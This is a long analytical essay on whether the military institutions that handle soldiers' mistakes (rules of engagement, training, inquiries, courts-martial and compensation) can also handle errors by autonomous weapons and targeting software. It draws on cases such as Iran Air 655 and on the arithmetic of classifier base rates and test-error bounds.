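# Human error and machine error in war: whether the institutions that handle soldiers' mistakes can handle those of autonomous systems

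## Mistakes in war and the claim that institutions handle them

Soldiers in war sometimes kill people by mistake, including civilians and comrades. Armed forces expect this and have institutions to deal with it. Training and rules of engagement (orders stating when, where and against whom soldiers may use force) reduce mistakes. A chain of command sets out who may decide what. Afterwards, inquiries establish the facts, courts-martial (military criminal courts) try people who may be guilty, and the state can owe compensation for what its forces did wrong. These institutions developed to deal with human conduct, but some weapons now select targets on their own, and some software recommends targets to officers. Lawyers and soldiers disagree about whether the same institutions can handle machine errors.

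One American officer's bad decision illustrates the kind of mistake that military institutions have to handle. In August 2009 Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers, an elite infantry force, in the Khowst mountains of Afghanistan. According to his account in *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), his men were twenty hours into a twenty-seven-hour firefight and had already taken casualties. Radio intercepts indicated that enemy fighters were tracking the patrol and closing in. His snipers, using high-power scopes, reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Because all the information was consistent, he authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, wounding one Ranger with a bullet and nearly blinding another with a ricochet. Ramos told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his.

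Nobody in this story disobeyed an order, and no equipment failed. The agreement between the sources may have been weaker evidence than it seemed, since tired men who expect an enemy on a slope are apt to see one there. Ramos thinks that software comparing the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he objects to letting a machine make the decision. His account is a recollection after seventeen years, in an essay written to argue a position. Still, the army could question, correct or punish him, and he knew what he had done.

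### Errors, malfunctions, accidents and violations

Ramos's order was a human error, meaning a person's unintended failure of perception, judgment or action that leads to harm. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), a study of thousands of incidents, describes a simpler error, in which a pilot matched information about a threat to the wrong location and hit civilians and friendly forces there.

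A machine error is an output or action of a system that its users did not intend, whether or not any part of it malfunctioned. On 26 September 1983 the Soviet early warning system Oko reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, refused to pass the alert on as a confirmed strike. According to Malvisi's *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?* (2026), he reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles or more. The usual explanation of the false alarm is that sunlight glinted off high clouds, in which case the output was wrong even though the sensors worked as designed.

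A malfunction occurs when a part stops working as designed. In 2015, a US gunship's satellite radio, its only data link, failed on the night the aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. An accident is harm that occurs even though nobody misjudged anything and nothing broke. *“Mistakes” in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) found repeated cases in the US military's own files of civilians walking into a target area after the bomb had left the aircraft. A deliberate violation is an act that a person intends and knows is forbidden. In 1902, for example, the US Marine major Littleton Waller stood trial for the summary execution of eleven civilians on the Philippine island of Samar.

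Governments do not use these words so carefully. Hathaway and Khan, a law professor and an investigative reporter, point out that officials often call a strike a "mistake" or an "accident" to play down what went wrong, and they argue that a mistake can itself be a war crime. Real cases also mix the categories. According to Time, the American general who announced the findings on Kunduz spoke of "human errors, compounded by process and equipment failures". The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), uses the single term "failure" to cover human error, malfunction, bad code, jamming, enemy decoys and unanticipated situations.

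A Russian drone that killed three people in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 is harder still to classify. According to Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, it had learned from its training data to attack fuel canisters, and it miscalculated its flight path and exploded near people running for shelter. CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) reports that it hit a wall before reaching the target. This could be called an accident, since human pilots also hit walls, or a machine error, since the operators presumably did not intend that path. Moffett thinks the human choice to treat every fuel canister as a target was probably a war crime. The facts come from one side of the war. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) traces them to Ukrainian officials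 and to specialists who examined the wreckage. The label matters because engineers handle machine errors, prosecutors handle violations, and perhaps no one handles pure accidents.

### Weapons that select targets and software that recommends them

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes what was probably the first lethal use of such a system against people. Ten drones flew into a field near Bakhmut in 2024 and killed at least two soldiers. A Ukrainian drone maker said that AI had identified the targets. A decision-support system, such as the program Ramos wishes he had had on the ridgeline, recommends targets or actions and leaves the decision to a person.

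The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is less clear in practice than in the definitions. Under the American directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous if it attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A specific group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a given model. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) asks what happens if the formation scatters before the drones arrive and they search for the tanks individually. The same article describes the Altius drone, which can carry out a whole mission by itself but reportedly still needs an operator to approve each attack. It is semi-autonomous because of a policy that could change overnight. Autonomy also does not require recent AI, since the Israeli Harpy could find and destroy enemy radars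 without an operator's help in the early 1990s.

How a mistake is handled depends on whether a person stood between the machine's output and the attack and could have stopped it. Petrov is the standard example. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, thinks the example too comforting, and the two stories above suggest why. Petrov had reason to doubt his machine because five missiles made no sense as a first strike, while Ramos had three sources and no reason to doubt any of them. A human check catches an error when something looks odd to the person checking. Human and machine errors also differ in kind. Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, lists fabricated outputs, misclassification and opaque reasoning for machines, and stress, uncertainty and organisational pressure for humans. People under those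 strains are not always well placed to notice the machine's faults.

The law of armed conflict, the international rules on how war may be fought, applies whichever tool a commander picks. Its duty of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives, and its duty of precautions requires attackers to take feasible steps to verify targets and limit civilian harm. A weapon that misidentifies a farmer as a fighter and attacks him causes the harm that the duty of distinction is meant to prevent. A commander who launches it without asking whether it can tell the two apart may have breached the duty of precautions.

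### Five jobs

It helps to sort the institutions by the job they do, because a machine may upset one job and leave another untouched.

The institutions that handle soldiers' mistakes have five jobs. The first is to limit mistakes beforehand, through rules of engagement and training and, for equipment, through testing and legal review. The second is to assign authority through the chain of command, so that every use of force is some person's decision. The third is to find out what happened, through inquiries. The fourth is to judge fault, through courts-martial, lesser military discipline and occasionally international courts. The fifth is to repair harm, through payment, apology and the state answering for breaches of the law.

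The records US forces kept on air strikes in Iraq and Syria show that the jobs after the third depend on how well the third is done. Hathaway and Khan reviewed more than 1,300 assessments of reported civilian casualties from 2014 to 2018, which Khan had obtained by suing the Pentagon. If investigators judged a report credible, meaning that civilian casualties were more likely than not, the file usually recorded whether the strike had complied with the law and the rules of engagement, whether anyone had done wrong, and whether the military had approved a condolence payment. An officer could also add lessons for the future. If investigators judged a report not credible, the file generally ended there, with no legal analysis or follow-up. About 1,100 of the files ended that way.

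### Why armies tolerate honest mistakes

Ramos could have held his fire until someone was certain who the figures on the slope were. If they had been the fighters on the radio, the delay might have led to worse losses than two wounded Rangers.

Anyone deciding whether to shoot with incomplete information can make two mistakes, firing on the wrong people or sparing people who are about to attack. Given the same information, a stricter standard for firing makes the first mistake rarer and the second more common. Better information would reduce both, but in combat it often comes too late. A state that punished every wrong shot would therefore deter its soldiers from shooting and its officers from giving orders. It could not defend anyone under that policy, and few people would agree to serve.

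Gualdoni (2012), in *The Law of War*, claims that this has already happened in part, and that restrictive rules and heavier penalties keep soldiers from acting. He opens with a US patrol under fire in Wardak province in 2011. One patrol is weak evidence for such a broad claim, but the reasoning holds without it. A commentator in The Jerusalem Post draws the usual conclusion, that commanders should not be blamed for mistakes they could neither foresee nor prevent. The Pentagon's policy on machines makes much the same trade-off. The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job, and it does not count never attacking as a solution.

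A mistake is tolerated only if it was honest, the person took care, and someone investigates it afterwards, though criminal courts apply their own test to false beliefs. Part of the excuse applies only to people, because a frightened soldier who fires early is protecting his own life and a drone has none to protect. The Jerusalem Post's commentator also notes in the drone's favour that it does not tire or want revenge. It may therefore be fair to require a machine to wait longer before it fires. But the troops a drone is covering can still die while it waits, and a missile defence system has only seconds to respond, whoever is in charge of it.

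### The argument and its disputed steps

Many people who want to keep machines out of lethal decisions rely on a version of the following argument, though they seldom state it explicitly.

1. Nobody can eliminate mistakes in war.
2. Institutions make these mistakes tolerable.
3. They do so by acting on people, who can understand orders, learn, explain themselves, fear sanctions and deserve blame.
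4. Machines lack these capacities, or have them only in part.
5. So the institutions fail when a machine errs, unless they can act on the people around the machine or a substitute does the same job.

The fifth step, the conclusion, follows only if the third is taken to mean that the institutions work solely, or at least mainly, by acting on people.

Hardly anyone denies that there will always be mistakes in war, but people disagree about what this excuses. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in the 1980s that very complex systems will inevitably have accidents, which he called normal accidents. Hathaway and Khan agree that the strikes they studied resemble such accidents but deny that the errors were inevitable, because the same ones kept recurring and the military could have corrected their causes.

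They weaken the second premise more. In November 2016, a US special operations task force was looking for an explosives factory north of Raqqa, in Syria. Its operators saw white bags in a walled compound and thought they held ammonium nitrate. They hit a truck that had left the compound, mistook the blast for a secondary explosion, and won approval to strike three buildings by treating it as proof that the bags held explosives. A later assessment found no ammonium nitrate and no secondary explosion, and concluded that the site had more likely been a cotton gin. The military acknowledged two civilian deaths but ordered no full investigation because it expected no new lessons. The case does not appear to be isolated. The military attributed 4 percent of the cases it deemed credible to misidentification, while New York Times reporters who visited casualty sites found it a major factor in 17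 percent. Hathaway and Khan know of no US service member who has been held criminally responsible for such a strike. Their evidence covers one country's air war over a few years, and other armed forces may do better. But what counts as "tolerable" also depends on who is judging. In a survey they cite, 58 percent of Iraqis, who had to live under the coalition's air strikes, agreed that the strikes were inaccurate and harmed civilians.

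Premise 3 is right about some of the jobs but doubtful for others. Judging fault requires a person with a mind to examine, but a state can owe compensation even where no individual is guilty. In the reform proposals of Hathaway and Khan's article, which Khan stayed out of as a journalist, Hathaway argues that wider criminal liability for individuals would do little about errors that come from faulty systems, and that states should instead have a duty to fix those systems. If she is right, a good part of what institutions achieve never depended on fear or blame, and that part might carry over to machines fairly easily.

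People disagree about whether the fourth premise holds now, and even more about whether it will hold in the future. Ramos argues that AI computes but does not judge. A person in a second-storey window may be hanging out laundry or getting ready to shoot, and he doubts that more data will ever teach a machine what a soldier infers from the rest of the street. He names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, among those who regard such gaps as temporary. Both views may be right in different settings. CNA (2018), an American research organisation, observes that civilians are rare or easy to identify under water and in air defence, and Ramos also accepts that autonomous weapons may work in open ocean or structured airspace. Machines also have some of the other capacities on the list more clearly than others. Current AI models can follow written orders and produce an account of what they did,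 although the account may not give the real cause. Engineers can retrain a system after an error, which is learning of a sort, and the American directive makes rapid reprogramming a condition of fielding an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval. It is much harder to say what it would mean for a drone to fear or deserve prison.

The conclusion has drawn the most open disagreement. *Autonomous Weapons* (2017) argues that existing law is sufficient to regulate the technology. Human Rights Watch took the opposite view in 2015. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, its report concluded that there was no plausible way to settle who would answer for an unlawful attack by such a weapon, a problem now known as the responsibility gap, and that states should ban fully autonomous weapons. The US Department of Defense relies on the people around the machine, requiring appropriate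 care from everyone who authorises, directs or operates these weapons.

How far that can go depends on what those people could have known. The Future of Life Institute's *Who's to Blame Part 5* describes a hypothetical case in which an autonomous weapon fires a grenade into a house that it has classed as a sniper's nest, killing ten civilians. Soldiers who had fought in the area would have known that glare from a nearby glass building made the house a poor place for a sniper when patrols came by. No part of the weapon malfunctioned, but nobody had programmed it to take the glare into account, and the soldiers whose knowledge would have saved the civilians were not making the decision.

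## Rules of engagement

No army can post someone with local knowledge beside every weapon, so commanders write part of what they know into orders before the fighting starts. Rules of engagement are the main orders of this kind. They combine law with policy, since a government may forbid a lawful attack that would anger an ally or widen the war. The United States keeps much of its rulebook secret, but *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter of the US Army's Operational Law Handbook for military lawyers, reprints the unclassified parts.

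### What the rules contain

Under the American standing rules, which date from 2005, soldiers may attack people either for what they are doing or for belonging to a particular force. Conduct justifies an attack if it is a hostile act or shows hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack on US forces or on people they protect, or the use of force to obstruct their mission. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force. "Imminent" need not mean immediate, and soldiers at any level may judge it from everything they know at the time. Once a senior authority has declared an enemy force hostile, soldiers may attack its members on sight, unless they are surrendering or too sick or badly wounded to fight.

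A soldier has to know whom he is looking at, so rules for particular operations usually require positive identification. US forces have commonly defined this as a reasonable certainty that the target is a legitimate military one, without specifying a percentage.

Commanders always have the right and the duty to defend their units, regardless of any limits on how they carry out a mission. But they may restrict when individual soldiers fire to protect themselves, because the rules treat individual self-defence as part of unit self-defence.

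The secretary of defense approves the standing rules. Commanders at each lower level can tighten them for their own forces, as long as they notify the secretary. A task force commander might restrict artillery fire at places nobody can observe. A few weapons and tactics need approval at the highest level. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, describe a similar hierarchy of approval for attacks that may harm civilians: staff use the weapon's precision, its blast and the nearby buildings to estimate likely civilian casualties, and a higher estimate requires a more senior officer to approve the attack. An infantryman gets a version of the rules short enough to fit on a pocket card. He will have no time to read it in a firefight, so he depends on what he learned in training.

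Rules of engagement can be much stricter than the law, which forbids attacks only if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage, so an attacker may lawfully kill civilians he expected to kill. In May 2013 the Obama administration adopted a policy for counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields that required "near certainty" that no non-combatant would be hurt. Charles Dunlap, a retired US Air Force general who teaches law, criticizes this standard in War on the Rocks' *Civilian Casualties, Drones, Airstrikes and the Perils of Policy*. He argues that it encourages enemies to surround themselves with civilians, and he wonders whether al-Qaeda kept two Western hostages near its commanders in Pakistan for that reason. A US drone strike killed both hostages. Dunlap has no evidence about al-Qaeda's motive, and the case also points to a different weakness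 in the standard. American officials said they had no reason to believe hostages were present, so they could be nearly certain and still be wrong. Dunlap's stronger argument is that a terrorist whom a strict rule spares may go on to kill civilians, and hardly anyone counts those deaths against the rule.

### Deciding in advance

A soldier at a checkpoint may have a few seconds to decide whether an approaching car carries a bomb. Rules and procedures let his superiors make part of that decision in advance. American units put out signs, barricades and loudspeakers, and then use lasers and warning shots. These measures give the driver chances to stop and give the soldier evidence. A driver who ignores all of them is more likely to be attacking, though he may instead be frightened or unable to read the signs.

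Afterwards, investigators can judge the soldier by the same rules, asking whether he saw a hostile act, gave a warning if he had time, and had the approval he needed. The answers do not depend on the outcome, so a soldier can follow every rule and still kill a farmer, or break one and hit a real bomber. Since the rules refer to what he knew at the time, a reasonable but false belief will often satisfy them.

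Afghanistan provides some evidence on whether stricter orders reduce the harm. In July 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, the new commander of the NATO-led force, issued a directive limiting air strikes and artillery near homes, accepting that this would put his troops at more risk. The directive supplemented the rules of engagement and had the same function. Joseph Felter and Jacob Shapiro, in Dædalus' *The Changing Rules of War* (2017), compared the force's records from before and after. They calculated civilian casualties per combat incident, so that a lull in the fighting would not look like restraint, and averaged the figures over four-week periods from January 2009 to January 2010. Casualties caused by the NATO-led force fell from about four per hundred incidents to two, while those caused by insurgents stayed at about fifteen. In the year after the directive, total casualties attributed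 to American, NATO and Afghan government forces fell by 28 percent, and deaths from air attacks fell by more than a third.

The steady insurgent figure makes it less likely that a change in record-keeping produced the drop. But the before-and-after comparison includes no similar force left under the old orders, and the force itself counted the casualties it caused. The drop also began in late May, when commanders started to stress the problem, several weeks before the directive, so their attention may have mattered as much as the directive's text.

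The restraint had drawbacks. Felter and Shapiro quote an officer's account of a Ranger platoon that came under fire from a thick-walled compound. One man was seriously wounded, and the platoon asked for a helicopter to fire a missile, but its superiors refused and told it to withdraw. Total civilian deaths rose that year. The Taliban caused most of them, and Felter and Shapiro think the limits on firepower probably contributed by protecting the Taliban. A British sergeant complained that his men could not shoot back at people shooting at them. The directive had never taken away the right of self-defence, so the order had apparently become stricter as it passed down the chain of command. When General David Petraeus took over in 2010, he barred subordinate commanders from adding their own restrictions.

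### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

In 1987 the US frigate Stark held its fire as an Iraqi aircraft approached, and the aircraft's missiles killed 37 of the ship's crew. That mistake led to revised rules of engagement for commanders in the Gulf. According to the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the new rules made it clear that a captain had to protect his ship and did not have to wait to be shot at before responding to hostile intent. On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes, operating under these rules, made the opposite mistake when it shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board.

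The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civil and military aircraft shared. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the airliner accurately but could not identify its type, which was the crew's job. One operator picked up an identification signal associated on the ship with Iranian F-14 fighters, possibly because his equipment was still pointed at the airfield and caught another aircraft's signal. He announced an F-14. One officer suggested that it might be an airliner, but nobody else disputed the label. When the aircraft was less than fifteen miles away, another crew member reported that it was descending, as an attacker might, although it was climbing. Three colleagues also believed it was descending, and the investigators could not explain why. According to the Los Angeles Times editorial *Tragedy Without Blame*, the ship's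 screens showed the correct figures, and the crew of at least one other American ship nearby read the same information correctly.

Captain Will Rogers had less than five minutes after learning of the aircraft to decide whether to fire. The aircraft did not answer repeated warnings. He decided to fire twenty to thirty seconds after the first report that it was descending.

Whether the rules allowed this depends on how much evidence of hostile intent they required. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed the investigation and accepted that the crew had made mistakes, but he argued that none had been decisive. Without the F-14 label, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. It had come from a partly military airfield, was flying straight at the ship during a battle and was not replying.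 Crowe wrote that Rogers could suspect it "until proved otherwise". Making an aircraft in the wrong place prove its innocence nearly reverses the standing rules, which require a demonstration of hostile intent before a ship fires. Crowe was also defending a service whose first account he had given himself. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that he had told the public the aircraft was diving, outside its normal corridor and flying at more than 500 miles an hour. The investigation found that it was climbing, inside the corridor and slower.

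No one faced disciplinary action. Another officer had received a private letter of censure, meant to teach rather than punish, but the secretary of defense had it withdrawn. Rogers later commanded a naval tactical training group, received the Legion of Merit and retired in 1991. The secretary did announce changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Crowe suggested looking at whether the main screen could show in words that an aircraft was ascending or descending.

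If Aegis had been firing automatically, under a rule to attack aircraft that descend towards the ship at a fighter's speed, the passengers would have lived, because the system had the right data. But if the rule had been based on Crowe's reasons, so that Aegis attacked any unidentified aircraft that came from a military airfield, closed on the ship during a battle and ignored warnings, it would have killed the same 290 people without misreading anything. Automation could have removed the crew's error of perception, but people would still have decided beforehand how much evidence was enough to attack.

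### Which rules a machine can follow

Some rules are easy to apply to machines. A commander can confine a drone to a square on the map, make it stop searching after forty minutes and limit it to two attacks. The drone needs only a position, a clock and a counter to comply, and unless someone jams its navigation, it may keep to these limits better than a tired platoon. It also won't tighten them on its own, as happened with the order that reached the British sergeant. Warships have long carried a gun, the Phalanx, that can fire automatically at incoming objects within a set range of speeds and altitudes.

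A rule that limits an autonomous system to certain types of target is only as reliable as the system's ability to recognise them. If the rule is "tanks only", for example, the system may still attack a tractor that its software mistakes for a tank.

Hostile intent is harder to detect, because no sensor measures it. American soldiers learn to recognise it in exercises where actors walk up to a roadblock calmly, become agitated and may start shooting. Software could also learn from recorded examples, but they would need to resemble the place where it is used. Schmitt and Thurnher, both military lawyers, take up the roboticist Ronald Arkin's idea that programmers can make a machine wait until someone fires at it, or even expose itself to draw fire. The machine can then ignore intent and respond to hostile acts, at least where nobody depends on it for protection.

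Once an enemy force has been declared hostile, soldiers can attack its members without first judging their intent. Against an armoured column in a desert, a machine might need only to recognise the vehicles. But it still must not attack people who surrender or can no longer fight. A crew climbing out of a damaged tank may be giving up or moving to a better firing position, and a man lying still may be dying or aiming a weapon. It is also unclear how a soldier should surrender to a machine that cannot take him prisoner.

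Schmitt and Thurnher answer that a person can make these judgments beforehand, so the machine does not have to. An officer could set the maximum number of civilian casualties acceptable for destroying a tank. They suggest that a limit of one would generally be reasonable in intense fighting, and that the commander should not use the weapon when even one would be too many. Programmers could also set a level of doubt above which the weapon holds its fire. The doubt would increase if the target were the size of a child and decrease if it were carrying a weapon. Schmitt and Thurnher compare such settings to rules of engagement, and expect them to be stricter than the law requires.

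Rules of engagement are comparable to a machine's settings up to a point. But the rules are mostly permissions, and soldiers often do less than they permit. In January 2010 a crowd in Garmsir, in southern Afghanistan, threw bricks at US Marines because of a false rumour that Americans had defaced a Koran. Several Marines were concussed. Their rules would have justified more force, according to Felter and Shapiro, but they did not use it, and the crowd went home when it learned that the rumour was false. A machine attacks once the conditions in its settings are met, unless someone has programmed a reason not to.

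The drafters of human rules also rely on the reader to fill gaps. The American text tells commanders that the rules "can never substitute for their sound judgment". Soldiers who find refugees in a street that their orders describe as empty can see that the orders are out of date. Schmitt and Thurnher concede that a machine's settings can also become outdated, for instance when the daily movements of people in the target area change. They write that the decision to use a machine generally becomes less reasonable the longer it operates after a person last adjusted it. That is a strong argument for limiting missions to short periods and small areas, which are also the limits that machines follow best.

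### Accuracy and positive identification

An accuracy figure from a manufacturer would not be enough to show that a system meets the requirement of positive identification. Suppose a classifier, meaning software that sorts sensor data into categories, scans 10,000 people in a town, 100 of whom are hostile. It correctly classifies 99 percent of the hostile people and 99 percent of everyone else. It therefore flags 99 hostile people, but it also flags 1 percent of the 9,900 others, which is another 99 people. Half of its 198 flags are wrong.

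The 99 percent is the chance that the classifier is right about someone whose status is already known. A soldier deciding whether to shoot needs the chance that a flagged person is hostile, and this also depends on how many hostile people there are. The same software gives very different results in different places:

| Hostile people among 10,000 | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
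|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 990 | 90 | 92% |
| 100 | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| 10 | about 10 | about 100 | 9% |

For 99 percent of the flags in the middle row to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only one of the 9,900 others. That is an error rate of about 0.01 percent, one hundredth of its actual rate. Tests before fielding can measure the error rates, but not how many hostile people will be on the street where the weapon is used.

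A second check would help greatly if its errors were independent of the first. Another classifier of the same quality, applied to the 198 flagged people, would again flag about 98 of the hostile ones and only one of the others. But two systems trained on the same images, or operating in the same fog, will tend to make the same mistakes, as will people. Crowe noted that the three sailors who agreed that the aircraft was descending may not have reached that view independently. A human reviewer is also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking.

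A confidence score for a single target does not solve the problem either. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) gives the example of a ground robot that reports 95 percent confidence that it is facing an enemy truck. The score measures how well the image fits the software's model of a truck. If the enemy has put up cardboard cut-outs of wheels to fool the sensor, or fog is making every vehicle look like a truck, the score can stay at 95 percent while the real chance that the robot is facing an enemy truck is close to zero.

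Soldiers picking fighters out of a crowd face the same arithmetic, probably with a higher error rate. But they can use what they know about the place, and a programmer can give a machine an estimate based on similar knowledge. Positive identification by machine would then depend on that estimate as well as on the classifier, and somebody would have to keep the estimate current.

### The ethical governor

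Arkin made the best-known attempt to build the rules into the weapon. In work published from 2007 to 2009, he proposed an "ethical governor", named after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. This software sits between the program that proposes an attack and the weapon that would carry it out. It first checks the proposal against prohibitions drawn from the law of armed conflict, then checks whether the mission's rules of engagement call for the attack. It blocks the attack if either check fails. Otherwise, it compares the available weapons and aiming points, estimates the civilian harm from each, and releases the weapon only if one of the options is acceptable. In one of his team's simulations, a drone detected enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor withheld fire because the site was protected.

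Arkin thought that such a machine could eventually behave better than soldiers, who get frightened and angry. Human Rights Watch objected in 2012 to the idea that a robot could weigh civilian harm against military advantage, because it regarded that judgment as a matter of human psychology. Schmitt and Thurnher reply that the law holds people to a standard of reasonableness and that it would be wrong to demand more of machines. Their reply partly answers the objection, since an officer can do the weighing in advance, but it does not deal with wrong inputs. The governor works on labels supplied by other software, and if that software labels a wedding party as fighters, every check can run correctly and the attack will still go ahead. Arkin's team wrote the constraints by hand in formal logic. Current language models can process rules in ordinary English, which would make the drafting easier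 but would not correct a wrong label.

### Advance control directives

Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposes that before anyone deploys an autonomous system, the responsible commander should sign an "advance control directive" setting out what the system may do while no human can intervene. She takes the idea from medicine, where patients can state in advance which treatments they would accept if they became unable to decide.

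Before signing, the commander spends a long time working through possible missions in simulation with lawyers, engineers and operators. They slow down encounters that would last milliseconds and speed up undersea patrols that would be too dull to follow in real time. The resulting document describes the system and the terrain and weather it can handle. It lists the authorised missions, the legal obligations, and the commander's goals and tolerance of risk. It also records who is responsible for which functions and what data the system must keep for a later review. Devitt expects the document to connect with the rules of engagement, but it would be far more detailed than a pocket card because a machine needs many more situations spelled out.

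Devitt herself raises the most damaging objection. After more than forty years of use, there is a good deal of evidence that advance care directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter. Illnesses develop in ways that patients did not foresee, and the choices that arise differ from the ones they considered. War is probably even harder to plan for, since an enemy tries to create situations that nobody expected. She replies that commanders can restrict a machine to functions for which planning does work, and that a machine will not depart from what they authorised. Restricting the functions seems right, but constancy is less of an advantage than it sounds, because a machine that never deviates will also follow its instructions when they no longer make sense. She also leaves open whether such systems can be predictable enough.

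Another objection is that a patient who signs a consent form accepts risk to himself, while a commander who signs accepts risk to other people. Devitt answers that the commander still risks legal liability and lasting guilt. She adds a condition from medical consent that may be the most useful part of the proposal. A patient who agrees to a treatment on misleading information has not really consented, and in her view a commander who signs without the relevant facts cannot be morally responsible for what follows. If a contractor told him that a classifier was 99 percent accurate but left out how often its flags were wrong, his signature would do little to make him responsible.

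How practical it is to write such a directive depends on the mission. A directive for a torpedo sent to disable one ship could be short. One for an armed drone over an inhabited town would have to define surrender, limit how much doubt is acceptable and estimate how many hostile people were there. That estimate could be wrong by the time the drone arrived.

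## Training for people, testing for machines

When a soldier's orders no longer fit the situation, he relies on his training. A machine has only what its developers built into it, and its commander has only the developers' test results to judge it by. Armed forces certify both soldiers and machines before sending them to war, but on very different evidence.

### What training certifies

A US Army soldier qualifies with a rifle by hitting at least 23 of 40 pop-up targets. No engineer would release an autonomous weapon after only 40 trials, especially if it had missed the target in 17 of them.

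The army can accept such a short test because it measures one skill that recruits usually lack. It doesn't check whether a recruit can tell a child from a man or understands why someone is waving a white cloth, since nearly every adult can already do both. Soldiers repeat tasks such as clearing a jammed weapon until they can do them when tired and frightened. Units then practise together. At Fort Irwin in California, they fight mock battles against a resident force that tries to surprise them, then review what went wrong.

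When an army certifies a soldier, it has tested a skill he practised recently, and it expects him also to cope with situations nobody rehearsed. It retests the skill because skills fade, but it bases the expectation mostly on long experience of what people are like.

Training sometimes fails. In the Vincennes case, the Navy's investigators suggested that crew members had unconsciously fitted the data to the attack they expected. The investigators called this "scenario fulfillment". Training can contribute to it, because a crew that rehearses mainly against attackers gets little practice at recognising anything else.

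### Legal review and the American directive

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires its parties to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. Government lawyers reviewing a new weapon ask whether a treaty bans it, whether it causes needless suffering, and whether a user can direct it at a military target and limit its effects. The treaty doesn't set a procedure or require states to publish anything, and only a minority of its parties are known to carry out regular reviews. The United States has never ratified the protocol but has reviewed its weapons since the 1970s.

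For a rifle, an Article 36 legal review covers only the weapon, and the army separately trains the soldier who decides where to fire. An autonomous weapon selects its own targets, so the lawyers also have to judge how well it recognises them, and for that they need the engineers' test results. Their answer will also depend on where the weapon is used. A weapon that is lawful against warships in open sea may be indiscriminate in a busy port, so a useful review has to state the conditions it covers.

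The American directive, 3000.09, adds other duties, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) lists the main ones. Developers must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or stop or ask for further input. Operators must learn what its autonomy can and cannot do, through an interface they can readily understand. If machine learning or anything else changes how the weapon operates, it must go through testing again.

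The US Department of Defense also requires senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons, once before development and again before fielding. It describes this review as additional to the testing that every weapon gets. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that defend bases or ships against sudden or massed attacks, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when there is an urgent military need. It is hard to tell whether the review has ever stopped a weapon. According to Breaking Defense, no weapon had been required to go through it as of 2019. When the department revised the directive in January 2023, Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told the same outlet that he thought the text was meant to "give a green light to commanders and project managers". Later that year the department would not tell DefenseScoop (2023) whether any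 system had been reviewed.

The 2023 version stayed in force through 2025. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a memorandum on AI in national security that President Trump signed on 5 June 2026 gave the secretary of defense 90 days to issue an update and required annual reviews after that. The deadline fell in early September, but no revised text seems to have become public by early December. The memorandum also requires the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and, according to DefenseScoop (2026), reverses several Biden-era oversight requirements. Senator Ruben Gallego asked the secretary in a letter that June how he would limit the risks if the revision sped up fielding or shortened testing. The first dangers Gallego (2026) names are to American troops, allies and partners, who would be closest to a weapon that failed.

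### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a weapon goes through 3,000 trials without an error. A weapon with a 0.1 percent chance of error in each trial would do this about 5 percent of the time, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The testers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the true error rate is no higher than about 0.1 percent, which allows up to about ten errors on average in 10,000 uses. The true rate may be much lower, but 3,000 trials are too few to establish that.

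The upper bound on the error rate is approximately three divided by the number of error-free trials. Testers need 30,000 error-free trials for a bound of one in 10,000, and three million for one in a million. A single error among the 3,000 trials raises the bound to about 0.16 percent. Forty perfect shots on the rifle range would give a bound of about 7 percent.

All of this assumes that the trials are a fair sample of the situations in which troops will use the weapon. Suppose that 2 percent of encounters in the field involve something that never came up in testing, say trucks piled with refugees' mattresses, and that the weapon gets half of them wrong. In 10,000 uses it will encounter 200 such trucks and make 100 errors, ten times what the bound seemed to allow. More trials of the same kind would not reveal the problem.

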